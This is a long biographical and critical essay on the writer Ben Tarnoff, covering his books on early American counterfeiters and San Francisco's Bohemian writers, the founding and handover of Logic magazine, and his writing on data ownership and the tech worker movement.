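# Ben Tarnoff: from popular historian to co-founder of Logic magazine and critic of the tech industry

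## Early career and two popular histories, 2007–2014

Ben Tarnoff is an American writer and technologist. According to Utrecht University's profile *Ben Tarnoff*, his field is the political economy of technology, which is roughly the study of who owns the networks and machines, who works on them and who profits. He started out as a popular historian, took an engineering job in San Francisco, and in 2017 launched Logic, a small print magazine about technology, with four other people. His first two books were *Moneymakers* (2011), about counterfeiters in early America, and *The Bohemians* (2014), about the young Mark Twain and his fellow writers in San Francisco. *Voices from the Valley* (2020), made with Moira Weigel, is a collection of interviews with tech workers. *Internet for the People* (2022) is about how the internet passed from public to corporate ownership. *Muskism* (2026), written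 with the historian Quinn Slobodian, is about the economic and political order they see forming around Elon Musk's companies.

Tarnoff grew up in San Francisco and studied literature at Harvard, according to a biography by Montalvo Arts, a California arts centre. He graduated in 2007. He worked in New York as an assistant editor at Lapham's Quarterly, a magazine of history and literature, and freelanced for the San Francisco Chronicle. In 2013, before his second book came out, he wrote the introduction to a collection of Mark Twain's pieces for The Atlantic from 1874 to 1880. The Marginalian (2013), a literary website, recommended the collection. Both of his early books are narrative histories for general readers.

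### *Moneymakers*: counterfeiters and paper money

Tarnoff got the idea for his first book from Stephen Mihm's *A Nation of Counterfeiters* (2007), a history of forgery and capitalism in the early nineteenth century. After reading it, he telephoned Mihm and then began writing to archives and librarians around the country. This account comes from the acknowledgements in Tarnoff's book, which Wayne Homren quotes in *Book Review* (2011) in The E-Sylum, a newsletter for collectors of books on coins. Tarnoff told Zócalo Public Square, a California magazine, that he started the research early in the financial crisis, when virtually all of the country's banks began to look like counterfeiting schemes. Penguin published the hardback in February 2011 and the paperback a year later under a new title, *A Counterfeiter's Paradise*.

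Counterfeiting flourished because the colonies, chronically short of gold and silver, turned to paper money. In 1690 Massachusetts began to print "bills of credit" to pay for a war with French colonists, and other colonies copied it. After the Revolution the Constitution forbade the states to issue currency, so they chartered private banks to issue it for them. In a 2011 article for Financial History, the magazine of a finance museum, Tarnoff counts 29 banks in 1800, 250 in 1816, and more than 10,000 kinds of note in circulation by the 1850s. Colonial bills had been easy to forge because they were crudely printed, but by then fakes were easy to pass because nobody could know what all the genuine notes looked like.

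Even a genuine note was sometimes worth little more than a fake. A banknote was a promise to pay coin on demand, but one Rhode Island bank had issued over $600,000 in notes by 1809 and held only $86.45 in coin, according to a review of *Moneymakers* in The New York Review of Books.

Tarnoff tells the story through three men, each from a different generation. Owen Sullivan came from Ireland as an indentured servant in 1742 and learned metalwork as the armorer of a militia regiment. He then became a silversmith in Boston and engraved plates for counterfeit money on the side. He was first arrested after a street quarrel in 1749 in which his wife, drunk, called him a "forty-thousand-pound moneymaker". He later moved to the Oblong, a thinly settled strip on the disputed border of New York and Connecticut. Malanowski, in *Valley forged*, another review of the book, points out that a constable who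 stumbled on the workshop could not be sure he had authority there. From there Sullivan ran a gang that passed counterfeit notes in several colonies. Connecticut caught him in 1756 and sent him to New York, where counterfeiting was punishable by death, and he was hanged.

David Lewis counterfeited money in the heyday of private banknotes, first near the Canadian border and then in rural Pennsylvania. He turned informer in jail, won a governor's pardon in 1819, took up robbery, and died in a cell the next year after refusing to let a surgeon amputate his gangrenous arm. The sources on his life are poor. In the best-known tale, Lewis lends a widow the money to pay a constable and then robs the constable of it, but Tarnoff warns that such stories changed with each teller. Much of the rest comes from a confession that a journalist seems to have invented. *Lewis the Robber*, a local-history page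 from Gardner Library, calls the confession "likely fictional". It also gives his birth year as 1790, two years later than Tarnoff does.

Samuel Curtis Upham is much better documented, and his business shows most clearly how a piece of paper acquires value. Upham kept a shop at 403 Chestnut Street in Philadelphia. One day early in 1862, his customers all wanted the Philadelphia Inquirer because it had printed a picture of a $5 Confederate note on its front page. According to Financial History, Upham bought the plate from the Inquirer's publisher, ordered 3,000 copies on French letter paper, and sold them for a cent each. A strip along the bottom margin identified each note as a facsimile and gave his name and address. This was legal because no Northern law protected Confederate money.

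The souvenirs then spread to the South. Soldiers trimmed off the strip and spent the notes as money, according to The Historic New Orleans Collection's *The Battleground of Banking*. By April 1862 the notes had reached Richmond, the Confederate capital, where a Treasury officer persuaded a newspaper to warn the public. In August a gold dollar cost two Confederate dollars, so someone who passed a one-cent souvenir to a Southern farmer got goods worth about $2.50 in gold. Upham advertised widely, halved his price when competitors appeared, and later estimated that he had printed $15 million in Confederate money.

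How much harm Upham did is harder to say, and Tarnoff does not exaggerate it. By the end of 1862 a gold dollar cost $3.25 in Confederate paper, but Tarnoff (2011) attributes much of the currency's fall in value to news from the war: the battle of Antietam, Lincoln's move towards emancipation, and elections that left the Republicans in control of Congress. The Confederate $5 note promised payment six months after a peace treaty with the Union, so its value depended on the South's prospects, which, regardless of Upham, looked worse in December than they had in August.

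Tarnoff argues in *Moneymakers* that a note has value as long as the next person will take it, whoever printed it. Bankers and counterfeiters therefore met the same demand for credit, and he stresses that this credit paid for canals, railroads and farm improvements. When confidence failed, panic followed. Tarnoff blames borrowers as well as bankers, writing that farmers who had borrowed heavily to develop their land responded to the Panic of 1819 by "blaming everyone but themselves". He also faults Andrew Jackson for destroying the Second Bank of the United States, the one institution that had kept state banks from printing too much money. Congress solved the problem during the Civil War by making federal notes legal tender and taxing the state banks' notes out of existence. Tarnoff concluded, for readers in 2011, that an economy without "a meaningful role for government" will keep swinging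 between boom and bust.

Tarnoff took the comparison between bankers and forgers rather far when he told Zócalo Public Square that counterfeiters were about as honest as the bankers of their time. Even a reckless bank usually lent its notes to borrowers who owed the money back, and it might redeem a few of those notes, whereas a forger spent his notes and left the last holder with the loss. The comparison is more useful for explaining why people accepted bad notes than for judging the people who made them.

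Reviewers mostly liked the book, but for different reasons. Alice Gregory, in Ideastream Public Media's *Sneaky 'Moneymakers' Saw Counterfeiting As Craft*, enjoyed the storytelling and the links to the recession. Homren, who knew the subject as a collector, had feared a rehash but thought Tarnoff, writing as a historian, did a wonderful job of putting the events in context. He also admired the more than 80 pages of notes but wanted more pictures. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the three lives alone would scarcely deserve attention and that the economic history made the book worthwhile. The same reviewer credited Tarnoff with a better grasp of economics than many historians have. Bodenhorn (2012) reviewed the book for an academic journal, Business History Review.

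The News Tribune made a similar point as a criticism. Its reviewer found that Tarnoff strained to keep his counterfeiters at the centre and was much stronger on the financial world around them. The book does not fully overcome this problem. Sullivan had no part in the colonial quarrel over hard money, and Lewis had been dead for twelve years when Jackson turned on the Bank. Upham is the exception, because what he did and what happened to the currency belong to the same story.

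### *The Bohemians*: four writers in San Francisco

Tarnoff's second book follows four writers from 1863 to 1878. Mark Twain, 27, was a reporter from Nevada who came to San Francisco for a visit and was reluctant to leave. Bret Harte, a year younger and much better dressed, worked at the US Mint and was already the leading writer on the coast. Charles Warren Stoddard, a shy bookshop clerk who was gay before the language had a word for it, published his first poems under the name Pip Pepperpod. Ina Coolbrith, a poet and a niece of the Mormon prophet Joseph Smith, had left Los Angeles after her husband tried to kill her. According to Litseen's *The Bohemians in Fog City* (2014), which reported on a talk Tarnoff gave that April, he did about 70 percent of the research at the Bancroft Library in Berkeley. He also said at the talk that Ambrose Bierce, who wrote *The Devil's Dictionary*, would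 have been his fifth choice had there been room.

In the first chapter of *The Bohemians* (2014), Tarnoff gives mostly material reasons for the rise of San Francisco's literary scene during the Civil War era. The war never reached California, and Lincoln did not apply the draft there. Silver from Nevada and wartime demand made San Francisco rich. The fare west had kept out the very poor, so most settlers could read. In 1870 only 7.3 percent of Californians over ten could not write, compared with 20 percent nationally. San Francisco had more newspapers per person than any other American city, and some of their editors wanted poems and sketches.

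The book tells its story through three periodicals. The Golden Era was a weekly that miners and farmers loved, with a column for readers' poems. Its editor, Joe Lawrence, also wanted richer city readers and needed new talent to attract them. He found Harte setting type in the paper's office. Stoddard slipped his first poems into the paper's mailbox and ran away. Coolbrith and Twain followed. Harte wrote for the paper as "the Bohemian", borrowing the name of the penniless artists of Paris and New York for his own revolt against Californian money-worship. The Californian, which Harte started with Charles Henry Webb, was sharper and ran a lot of parody, so it was a good place for Twain to try out other people's voices. The Overland Monthly, with Harte, Coolbrith and Stoddard as its guiding editors, ran from 1868 to 1875.

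Tarnoff argues that these writers helped free American literature from the influence of New England and, behind it, Europe. Respectable literature then came from Boston, and Thomas Starr King, California's favourite preacher, wanted more of it. He wrote that the state "must be Northernized thoroughly". His protégés departed from Boston's model. In a mining camp, Twain heard a tall tale about a jumping frog, and in 1865 he turned it into a story in frontier speech that readers on both coasts loved. Tarnoff calls it "the Fort Sumter of American letters", after the fort where the Civil War began. Harte did something comparable in 1868 with "The Luck of Roaring Camp". The transcontinental railroad, finished in 1869, then connected the West to the Eastern market just as Western writing had become marketable.

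The story ends unhappily. Harte meant his verses about a Chinese card player as satire on anti-Chinese feeling, but they helped the campaign against Chinese immigration. In 1876 he and Twain wrote a play, *Ah Sin*, which Tarnoff calls "a moral failure", and working on it ended what remained of their friendship. Harte's talent had faded after he moved east. Coolbrith stayed behind to support her relatives and became a librarian.

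Most reviews were favorable. Meganne Fabrega, in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *'The Bohemians'* (2014), called the research meticulous and admired how Tarnoff supplied historical context without overwhelming the reader with facts. She said the book had permanently changed her picture of Twain. Publishers Weekly's *The Bohemians* (2014) praised the prose and how Tarnoff ties the new American vernacular to economics and geography, but called the revolutionary claims "ambitious".

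Kirkus Reviews (2014) was blunter. Its reviewer enjoyed the lively story but thought the subtitle hyperbolic. The reviewer found no case in the book that the four writers had revolutionised American literature, or that Stoddard and Coolbrith had affected it at all. Harte's career was over by 1871, which left Twain, who built his lasting reputation while living in New York and Connecticut. The friendlier reviews do not really answer this objection, because they praise the storytelling.

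The book largely meets this standard for Twain. Tarnoff shows him finding editors, rivals and a paying public in San Francisco, and then a story that made his name. But Twain adopted his pen name and wrote his first hoaxes in Nevada, before San Francisco had done much for him, and The Daily Beast's *How Mark Twain Became Mark Twain by Going to California* (2014) notes that his best novels drew on his boyhood. The Kirkus argument about Harte is weaker than it looks, because a writer can change what editors will buy and then burn out.

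Coolbrith and Stoddard are the book's weak point. The best one can say for them is that they helped edit Harte's magazine and that Coolbrith, a librarian, later encouraged the young Jack London. In *The Bohemians*, a review for Books & Culture, Nye found that Tarnoff struggled to make the pair interesting, and Nye caught himself waiting for Twain to come back. Katherine Bishop (2016), in *Projecting Mark Twain From Bohemia to Xinjiang*, an essay in American Studies, credits Tarnoff for admitting that Twain left no record of Coolbrith and that evidence of a friendship is scant. The admission also weakens his thesis, which depends on the writers having been a group. Bishop still enjoyed the book as a well-researched "romp" free of academic heaviness, while observing that its pages drip with description.

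The claim of independence from Europe is even weaker. Harte's favourite author was Dickens, Stoddard took the name "Pip" from *Great Expectations*, and the term "Bohemian" came from Paris. A smaller claim still holds. It is close to the wording Tarnoff often uses in the book, where the four "help" to loosen the East's hold on American writing, rather than the subtitle's claim that they "reinvented" it.

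Two reviewers in 2014 read the book as a comment on the present. The Marginalian's *From the Gold Rush to Silicon Valley* (2014) likened Twain to Steve Jobs because both left school early and found direction through type, Twain as a printer's apprentice and Jobs in a typography class. Nye compared the rush of new papers in the 1860s with the internet, where anyone could publish and much of the law had yet to be written. Tarnoff makes no such comparison in his opening chapter, though he describes an age in which technology was "disrupting tradition", a phrase more typical of San Francisco in 2014 than in 1863.

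## Founding, running and handing over Logic magazine, 2016–2025

*The Bohemians* was about writers who made their names in small San Francisco magazines. Within three years of publishing it, Tarnoff had moved back to the city for an engineering job and was starting a small magazine there with four others.

### The founders and their manifesto

Four of the five founders had studied at Harvard, according to Harvard Magazine's *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions*, and three of those four worked in or near the tech industry. The fourth, Moira Weigel, is married to Tarnoff. She was finishing a doctorate in comparative literature and film at Yale and had published *Labor of Love*, a book about the invention of dating. She had also begun writing about technology, almost without noticing. Jim Fingal had come to the Bay Area for an internship at The Believer, a literary magazine, but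 saw little room to grow there and joined a friend's music-recommendation company. Christa Hartsock was a developer fellow at the nonprofit Code for America and brought in writers from the feminist coding groups she belonged to.

Xiaowei Wang, the creative director, was the fifth. Wang is an artist, writer and coder who has worked as a software engineer at Mapbox, a mapping company, and as a designer at Meedan, a technology nonprofit, according to the Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *Xiaowei Wang*.

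The founders set out their complaint in Logic's *Disruption*, the manifesto that led the first issue. "Most tech writing is shallow and pointless," they wrote, but they blamed the way the work is organised more than the people who do it. In their account, publicists hand reporters a charming anecdote about a company's founder, and the reporters, who are underpaid and have a story due by the end of the day, print it. Editors want pieces that people will share, so stories present technology as either heroic or heinous, with the same few characters each time.

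Logic's founders wanted to ask how the tools work, who pays for and builds them, who gets richer or poorer because of them, and which futures they make possible or rule out. The name suited a magazine about both companies and machines because social scientists use "logic" for the rules that govern how groups of people operate, and engineers use it for the rules that govern paths to a goal. In everyday speech it also means something like being reasonable.

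The manifesto ends with the editors saying they have no interest in answers. This is a little coy, since people who ask whom a technology impoverishes already suspect that it impoverishes somebody. Weigel put it better when she told Leonard in an interview, *A New Tech Magazine For A New Movement*, that the editors and contributors shared a set of questions and were not promoting a particular position.

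The manifesto was online before Donald Trump won the presidency. Dubroy (2016) quoted a line from it on Twitter, with a link to the magazine's site, on 13 October, almost four weeks before the vote. The first issue, "Intelligence", followed in early 2017. This gap is probably why the sources disagree about the founding year. Leonard gives 2016, when the project began, while CLMP's *Logic Magazine*, an entry in a directory of small publishers, gives 2017, when the first issue came out. The manifesto's date also means that the founders' quarrel with the technology press began before Trump's election, although later accounts tend to start the story there.

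### Trump's election and *Tech Against Trump*

Trump's election changed what the founders thought the magazine was for. In *hello world*, the first issue's editorial, Fingal, Hartsock and colleagues admitted that for a while they could not see why anyone should write about anything except Trump. They carried on partly because they refused to let him take up all their attention. The more important reason, they thought, was that his victory had shown how little the supposed experts understood, which made stupid conversations about important subjects too dangerous to tolerate.

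They also called Trump "a creature of technology". They argued that automation had uprooted people who then voted for him, that social media had spread his rhetoric, and that his administration would hunt people "with databases and drones". The editorial is short and offers no evidence for these claims. The claim about automation is the weakest, because machines had been replacing factory workers for decades under presidents of both parties, so automation alone doesn't explain the result in 2016. The point about databases had more practical use, because some of the people who build and maintain government databases were likely to read Logic.

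The editors planned a Kickstarter campaign to pay for *Tech Against Trump*, a short book for tech workers. They told Harvard Magazine that it would chronicle resistance by technologists and tech workers and examine how employees could keep their companies' products from serving the new administration's agenda. The newsletter 5it (2017) announced the launch for Friday 9 June in Oakland. The book addressed its readers as people who make technology and might refuse to, whereas the manifesto had addressed them mainly as people who use it to find a flat or a date. Tarnoff developed this idea further in his journalism and in *Voices from the Valley*.

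5it also had Weigel choose some recent work by the magazine's contributors. Ava Kofman wrote about real-time face recognition, which was improving faster than the rules for using it as more police officers began to wear cameras. Miriam Posner explained why front-end programming, which builds the part of a website that visitors see, had become a field for women and lost prestige in the process. Tarnoff wrote about internet privacy and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. He thought net neutrality was a useful rallying cry but a poor basis for the longer fight to "democratize the digital sphere", and he spent much of the next five years trying to work out a better one.

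### How the magazine worked

The founders paid for the first issue from their own savings and printed 500 copies. They turned almost 30 people away from the launch party. More than 60 percent of the issue's costs went to writers, which Fingal called "a pretty political statement" in a trade that often expects people to write for exposure. The editors incorporated as a nonprofit soon afterwards. They chose print because, after studying how other small magazines survived, they concluded that only a printed product could sustain one, which Weigel found counterintuitive.

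Logic came out three times a year, each time on a theme. It had reached its twelfth issue by February 2021, when four of the founders spoke at Stanford, and its eighteenth by the end of 2022. It kept to this schedule even though nobody worked on it full time. The Stanford Daily's *Be shameless* (2021) lists the small staff's jobs besides editing, including laying out pages, dealing with the printer and mailing copies. Fingal once spent about three days packing, addressing and stamping an entire issue alone. In the first year he and his colleagues tracked subscriptions in a large spreadsheet and could not renew them automatically. Later they bought subscription software and handed the mailing over to their printer.

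Finding writers took just as much effort. The editors put out an open call for each issue but also commissioned many pieces by writing to people they wanted. When a Harvard law professor ignored several of Weigel's emails, she sat in on his seminar and asked him in front of the class. Tarnoff worried about relying too much on professors. Academics have the time and knowledge to write long articles, and he took an issue full of academics as a sign that the editors had not worked hard enough to find other writers.

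The anonymous interview was one way round this problem. The "Intelligence" issue ran a four-part interview with a data scientist about what "data science" means. A later issue, "Commons", interviewed an engineer at Amazon Web Services, the Amazon division whose computers run a large part of the internet. Weigel, who worked closely on it, told Leonard that press coverage before 2016 could give the impression that Silicon Valley had about five people in it. Logic's stated aim in CLMP's directory was to give a voice to the rank-and-file workers who build the technology. The magazine used "tech worker" broadly, for warehouse staff as well as programmers.

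An anonymous engineer can describe a product without clearing each sentence with the publicity department, but readers cannot find out whether the engineer has a grudge or how much of the company he or she has seen, so they have to trust the editors. Anonymity works best for explaining how a system runs, which another engineer can confirm or dispute, and less well for accusations about particular people. Logic used it well when it had an anonymous data scientist explain what the job consists of.

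The founders never fully agreed on what Logic was supposed to achieve. Tarnoff came to see it as an intellectual and cultural project. He argued that an organiser who makes people angry must also give them something to do about it, but that a magazine need not. When Logic began, he had liked polemics with a clear solution, but he had since grown more interested in contradictions and open questions. Wang thought the magazine was itself a kind of organising, since it built a community, and some readers had started to organise their workplaces after reading an article in it. Wang's example shows that the magazine sometimes had the effects of a campaign, though not that it was run as one.

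### "Beacons" and the Franck Report

The biggest change in Logic's direction began with a Twitter message from Tarnoff. In December 2020 he wrote to J. Khadijah Abdurahman, a stranger whose essay "On the Moral Collapse of AI Ethics" he had loved, because he wanted her to write for the magazine. She replied a couple of weeks later that she would rather edit a whole issue. Tarnoff took the idea to his colleagues, and Abdurahman made the issue, "Beacons," with Alex Blasdel, Logic's managing editor. It came out in December 2021. *Issue 15 Beacons* credits We Be Imagining, a project that Abdurahman directs, as the magazine's partner.

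Abdurahman (2021) wrote the lead essay, *A Body of Work That Cannot Be Ignored*, with contributions from Tarnoff and Blasdel. It opens with the Franck Report of June 1945, in which a committee of Manhattan Project scientists urged the US government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan. They suggested exploding one over a desert or a barren island instead, and warned that bombing Japan would lead to a nuclear arms race. Two months later the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Abdurahman argues that the scientists understood the weapon but not the government, and that they could have shared their knowledge outside the laboratory and built a mass movement instead of writing a letter at the last minute.

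Abdurahman saw the same mistake in the protest over Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google forced out in December 2020. Gebru had co-written a paper about large language models, the text-generating systems at the centre of Google's business. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" criticised the energy these models consume, the racism they reproduce and the advantage they give to dominant languages. Thousands of Google workers and outside supporters backed an open letter demanding that Google reinstate her and apologise. Abdurahman thought such a letter was nowhere near equal to the threat, because it appealed to a corporation's conscience.

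The comparison is right about leverage. People who petition the institution that did the harm have no next step if it refuses, unless they have also prepared a strike, a lawsuit or a law. But the two cases otherwise differ a good deal. Franck's committee worked under wartime secrecy, and its members could hardly have started a public movement without going to prison. Google's employees protested in the open. A letter with thousands of supporters is one way for workers to learn how many of them agree, so it can be an early step towards a movement even if it is a poor substitute for one. Google's workers also had a union by the time the essay appeared, and Tarnoff had pointed out to Leonard that it admitted subcontractors.

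Abdurahman complained that scholars of race and scholars of computing rarely read each other. Computer scientists treated racism as something technology causes and seldom as something built into it, while scholars of Black life had not made technology a central subject. The rest of the issue was meant to remedy this. Julian Posada wrote about Venezuelans who label data for AI systems for low pay. Other contributors sent poems from prison, a graphic story about internet shutdowns in Kashmir, and work on sex workers and disabled people.

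In a postscript to Abdurahman's essay, Tarnoff explained why the magazine needed her. He conceded that the manifesto's line about shallow tech writing had become "less defensible". Reporting on the industry had become very good during the "techlash", when public opinion turned against the big technology companies. But the belief that experts should settle the matter had not changed. He recalled a conference speaker who wanted to put the "smartest people" from industry, government and academia in one room and let them work it out. He thought new fields such as "AI ethics" and "responsible innovation" had mostly supplied more experts for such discussions.

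Tarnoff proposed looking at technology "from below" instead. He borrowed the philosopher Nancy Hartsock's argument that only the people a system dominates can fully understand it. Marx had said this about workers and capitalism, Hartsock said it about women and patriarchy, and Tarnoff extended it to technology. He then argued that people who see the system from below also gain the knowledge to run it, and that the internet would be better with more cooks and fewer lawyers in charge.

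He claimed more than he needed to. A Venezuelan data labeller knows things about AI that executives don't, such as what an hour of the work pays and what happens when the platform rejects it. But the labeller may not know what the finished model is for or who is buying it, and Logic had spent four years interviewing engineers because they knew how the systems worked on the inside. Abdurahman herself wanted computer scientists to explain those workings better to the public. It is more defensible to say that any account of a technology is incomplete, and often badly wrong, if it leaves out the people it affects. That is enough to justify "Beacons" and is also a good argument for giving those people a say.

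### The handover

By 2022 Tarnoff felt that Logic had outlived its usefulness. The politics had changed since 2017, and so had writing about technology. He told the core team, who all broadly agreed, and their first thought was to close the magazine. Abdurahman and Wang then proposed to keep it going by reinventing it.

Exhaustion was a major reason for the handover. In *Logic(s)*, their December announcement, Abdurahman and Wang (2022) described burnout as a constant concern and the core team as mostly unpaid. They named subscriptions as the only source of revenue, although the magazine also had paid memberships, which Logic(s)'s *Membership* page dates to 2020. Both kinds of income came from readers, not from foundations or companies. Logic had always paid its contributors, but it could not afford the extra editing and higher fees that would have brought in more poor and marginalised writers.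 Wang thought that a magazine run on free labour must eventually find a lot of money or accept that it will end.

The new editors took over in January 2023 and added an "(s)" to the name. Abdurahman and Wang called it the first queer Black and Asian tech magazine and promised to keep the founders' anti-capitalist outlook, although they were tired of critics who sprinkle the word "capitalism" on a story "like garnish". Their slogan was "marrying our thought to the poor", which meant using poor people's ideas as well as studying the harm done to them. It also meant reporting on the software that governments try out on poor people first, such as systems that decide who gets Medicaid (US health insurance for people on low incomes) or the UN refugee agency's biometric checks. They wanted more coverage of Asia and Africa, a column by high school students, and book reviews that did more than summarise.

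This time the magazine had funding. Incite, an institute at Columbia University, agreed to provide administrative and other support for three years to help make the magazine sustainable, according to its *Logic(s) Magazine* page. In *The Rain*, the editorial of the first new issue of Logic(s), the editors thanked the founders for handing over their institution and announced a multi-year grant from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and a gift from Omidyar. They could now pay above the market rate. They also criticized their host university, describing it as New York City's largest property holder and accusing it of continuing to dispossess local residents.

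Logic(s) (2024) dates the relaunch to 2022, when it was announced. Incite's date of 2023, when the new editors took charge and published their first issue, is more useful.

Issues of Logic(s) averaged 25 pieces in colour, including poetry, fiction and fashion, up from about eleven black-and-white articles in the old Logic. More than 25 editors, fact-checkers and fellows joined in 2024. But Logic(s) planned only two issues a year, and it published two in 2023, two in 2024 and one in 2025. At their old pace of three a year, the unpaid founders would have published nine in that time. The new magazine was meant to produce bigger issues and pay writers better, and it did both, but it now depended on grants and a university.

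In Logic(s)'s first editorial, the editors noted that short-term funding and university politics often kill publications like theirs. Their own arrangement lasted about as long as Incite had promised, and Incite now lists the magazine as a completed project, dated 2023–2025. But the departure does not sound planned. In the sales notice for issue 23, "Land", the editors announced that they had left Columbia "by the skin of our teeth" and asked readers to donate, subscribe or become members. They gave no reason for leaving.

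The "Land" issue is dated 1 November 2025 and includes Garcia's (2025) *Lincoln and the Harvester C-100*, a story about a farm robot in the Caribbean that saves its owner's garden from a property developer. In 2026 it was still the newest issue on Logic(s)'s *Digital* page, the magazine's web store. A year's print subscription costs $45 in the United States and covers two issues, according to Logic(s)'s *Subscribe* page. Logic(s) has not closed, but it is behind schedule and asking its readers to keep it going, much as Logic did.

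## The Guardian column and two books on the tech industry, 2016–2022

Tarnoff went into tech around 2015 because he needed a job. After writing his two histories, he had begun to feel aimless and isolated, he told Nelson in a 2023 interview for The New York Review of Books. The job gave him a subject, and from 2016 he wrote about the industry for The Guardian, mostly during Trump's first term, while also editing Logic. The Italian magazine Internazionale billed him at its festival as a Guardian columnist on technology and politics.

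### Columns on code, carbon and data

In September 2017 Tarnoff wrote in The Guardian about the campaign to teach more people to code. According to a later summary in Jacobin, a socialist magazine, he saw coding camps as a drive to lower wages. If schools turn out many more programmers, employers can pay each of them less. This is plausible, but Tarnoff himself later gave a counterexample in an essay for The Drift. FORTRAN and COBOL, two programming languages of the 1950s, simplified programming and were meant partly to reduce labour costs. Demand for engineers grew instead.

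Two years later he argued, again in The Guardian, that cutting carbon emissions would also mean using fewer computers. He took as a model the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed the machines that threatened to replace them. In *Internet for the People*, an interview named after his book, he told Hendrix (2022) that the Luddites had opposed particular machines that would make their families starve, rather than machinery in general.

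His most detailed proposal, about data, appeared in the Guardian in March 2018 and in a longer version in Logic the next month. In *The Data Is Ours!*, Tarnoff (2018) asked what would follow from taking seriously the cliché that data is the new oil. Companies extract data from people and machines, then refine it by combining it with other data. The public bears the harms, which include lost privacy and carbon emissions from data centres. He put those emissions about level with air travel's, which was probably too high because the comparison usually covers computing as a whole.

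Tarnoff wanted governments to nationalise data, as oil-producing countries have often done with their oil. A law would declare all data extracted in a country the common property of its residents. Companies would keep their data centres and work under something like a production sharing agreement, in which a government owns the oil while a contractor pays for the drilling and takes part of the revenue. The public's share would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which has paid every citizen a yearly dividend since 1982, generally $1,000 to $2,000 in the years before he wrote. Tarnoff justified common ownership on the grounds that one person's data is worth very little until a company combines it with everyone else's, so its value is a joint product.

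He admitted that this value is hard to measure. A Boeing 787 can produce more than half a terabyte of data on a flight, but nobody knows how much of Boeing's revenue comes from that data. The dividend would also be much smaller than Alaska's. Facebook took in about $56 billion worldwide in 2018, and a tenth of that, shared among all Americans, comes to roughly $17 each. Other companies would pay too, but it would take a great many companies of Facebook's size to fund the basic income that Tarnoff thought a generous dividend might become.

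He was bolder about planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners cannot replace markets because prices carry information that planners lack. Tarnoff thought data had made this objection obsolete: "Who needs prices when you know everything?" But a record of what people bought doesn't show what they would have given up to get it, or what they would want if something new were on sale. More data makes planning easier but doesn't settle what to do when people want incompatible things. Tarnoff partly concedes this when he says that democratic planning would have to serve many goals, while capitalism serves one.

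Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture, replied on his blog, Rough Type, in *I am a data factory (and so are you)*. He thought oil was the wrong comparison because people produce data by what they do, rather than holding it inside them ready to be extracted, and companies design their software to make them produce more. Carr therefore also objected to a Guardian essay in which Tarnoff and Weigel criticised the "tech humanists", former industry insiders who wanted less addictive products. They had pointed out that Facebook could embrace "time well spent" and still profit, by collecting richer data from fewer minutes. Carr found this trenchant but saw no reason to choose between criticising a product's design and criticising its ownership.

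Carr was right about that, and his warning about nationalised data was more serious. A state that relied on data revenue would have a reason to keep watching everyone, even if it never abused the records. Tarnoff had proposed democratic limits on what companies may collect, but a dividend would give voters a reason to loosen them. By 2022 Tarnoff was describing data as something companies "manufacture", which is closer to Carr's factory metaphor than to his own earlier comparison with oil.

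### Why office staff began to organise

On 17 May 2017 The Nation published two interviews by Tarnoff about opposition to Trump in Silicon Valley. In *Meet the Activists Organizing the Tech Sector Against Trump*, he spoke to Maria Noel Fernandez of Silicon Valley Rising about subcontracted service workers, who already faced low wages, high rents, discrimination and hostile immigration authorities before Trump took office. The other interview, according to his author page at The Nation, was with Maciej Cegłowski of Tech Solidarity and was about whether engineers could change the industry's politics. Over the next three years Tarnoff worked out how the service workers and engineers were connected.

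His fullest account is *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, a long essay that Logic published as a pamphlet in May 2020. It starts with the cooks, cleaners and guards whom tech companies hire through contractors. In 2016 they earned about $20,000 a year on average, less than the median annual rent in the surrounding county. About 5,000 of them unionised between 2014 and 2017. Above them are subcontracted office workers, who moderate posts, label data or write software without the pay and security of regular staff. Full-time employees, especially software engineers, are at the top.

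To explain why people at the top had begun to call themselves workers, Tarnoff borrowed the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's idea of a "contradictory class location". Like an owner, an engineer has high pay, some freedom and perhaps shares in the company, but like a cleaner, has no say over what the company builds. Which side matters more to the engineer depends on politics, and in Tarnoff's account Trump's election brought out the worker's side. Executives who had denounced Trump during the campaign met him at Trump Tower in December 2016. Their employees feared that the companies would build his promised registry of Muslims, and nearly 3,000 people in the industry signed a pledge to refuse.

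Workers who pledge to refuse still have to learn how. The Tech Workers Coalition, which a union organiser and a software engineer had founded in 2014, sent its recruits to help guards and cafeteria staff unionise. One Facebook employee told Tarnoff that he had shared the industry's hostility to unions until he joined the cafeteria campaign and saw that a union was "just a group of workers making demands together." He also learned practical skills, such as measuring how much of a workplace the organisers have reached.

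Google employees then used such methods against the company. In September 2017 Google signed a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to analyse drone footage. Staff circulated an open letter in February 2018, asked hostile questions at company meetings and made anti-Maven memes. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. Tarnoff argues that the employees won without a strike because engineers are expensive to hire and train and can easily leave, so managers fear low morale. A cook who complains alone has no such leverage, he argues, and needs a union contract.

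Between 2017 and 2018, protests by Google employees grew larger and turned against the company itself. In January 2017 more than 2,000 employees walked out over Trump's travel ban. The chief executive spoke at the protest, and the employees made no demands of the company. In November 2018 more than 20,000 walked out over Google's handling of sexual harassment, and their demands also covered contractors. Still, less than a tenth of Google's total workforce joined the larger walkout, based on its count a few months later of 102,000 employees and 121,000 temporary and contract workers.

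Tarnoff's evidence comes largely from organisers, and he discloses that he had been involved with the Coalition since 2016. It is good evidence of how activists came to see themselves but much weaker evidence about their colleagues. He leaves out Amazon's warehouse workers and gig drivers, though he calls them central to the movement and concludes that they should direct it. The Maven campaign does not support that conclusion, though it may be sound, because engineers won the campaign with a bargaining position that warehouse workers lack.

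Some office workers were also at risk. Tarnoff told Leonard that many of the leaders were women of colour or transgender people, who were more likely to be fired and would have more trouble finding another job. Google and Amazon had both fired white-collar organisers. In a January 2021 op-ed quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2021), he and Weigel warned that the unifying sense of crisis might fade once Trump left office, though the networks would remain.

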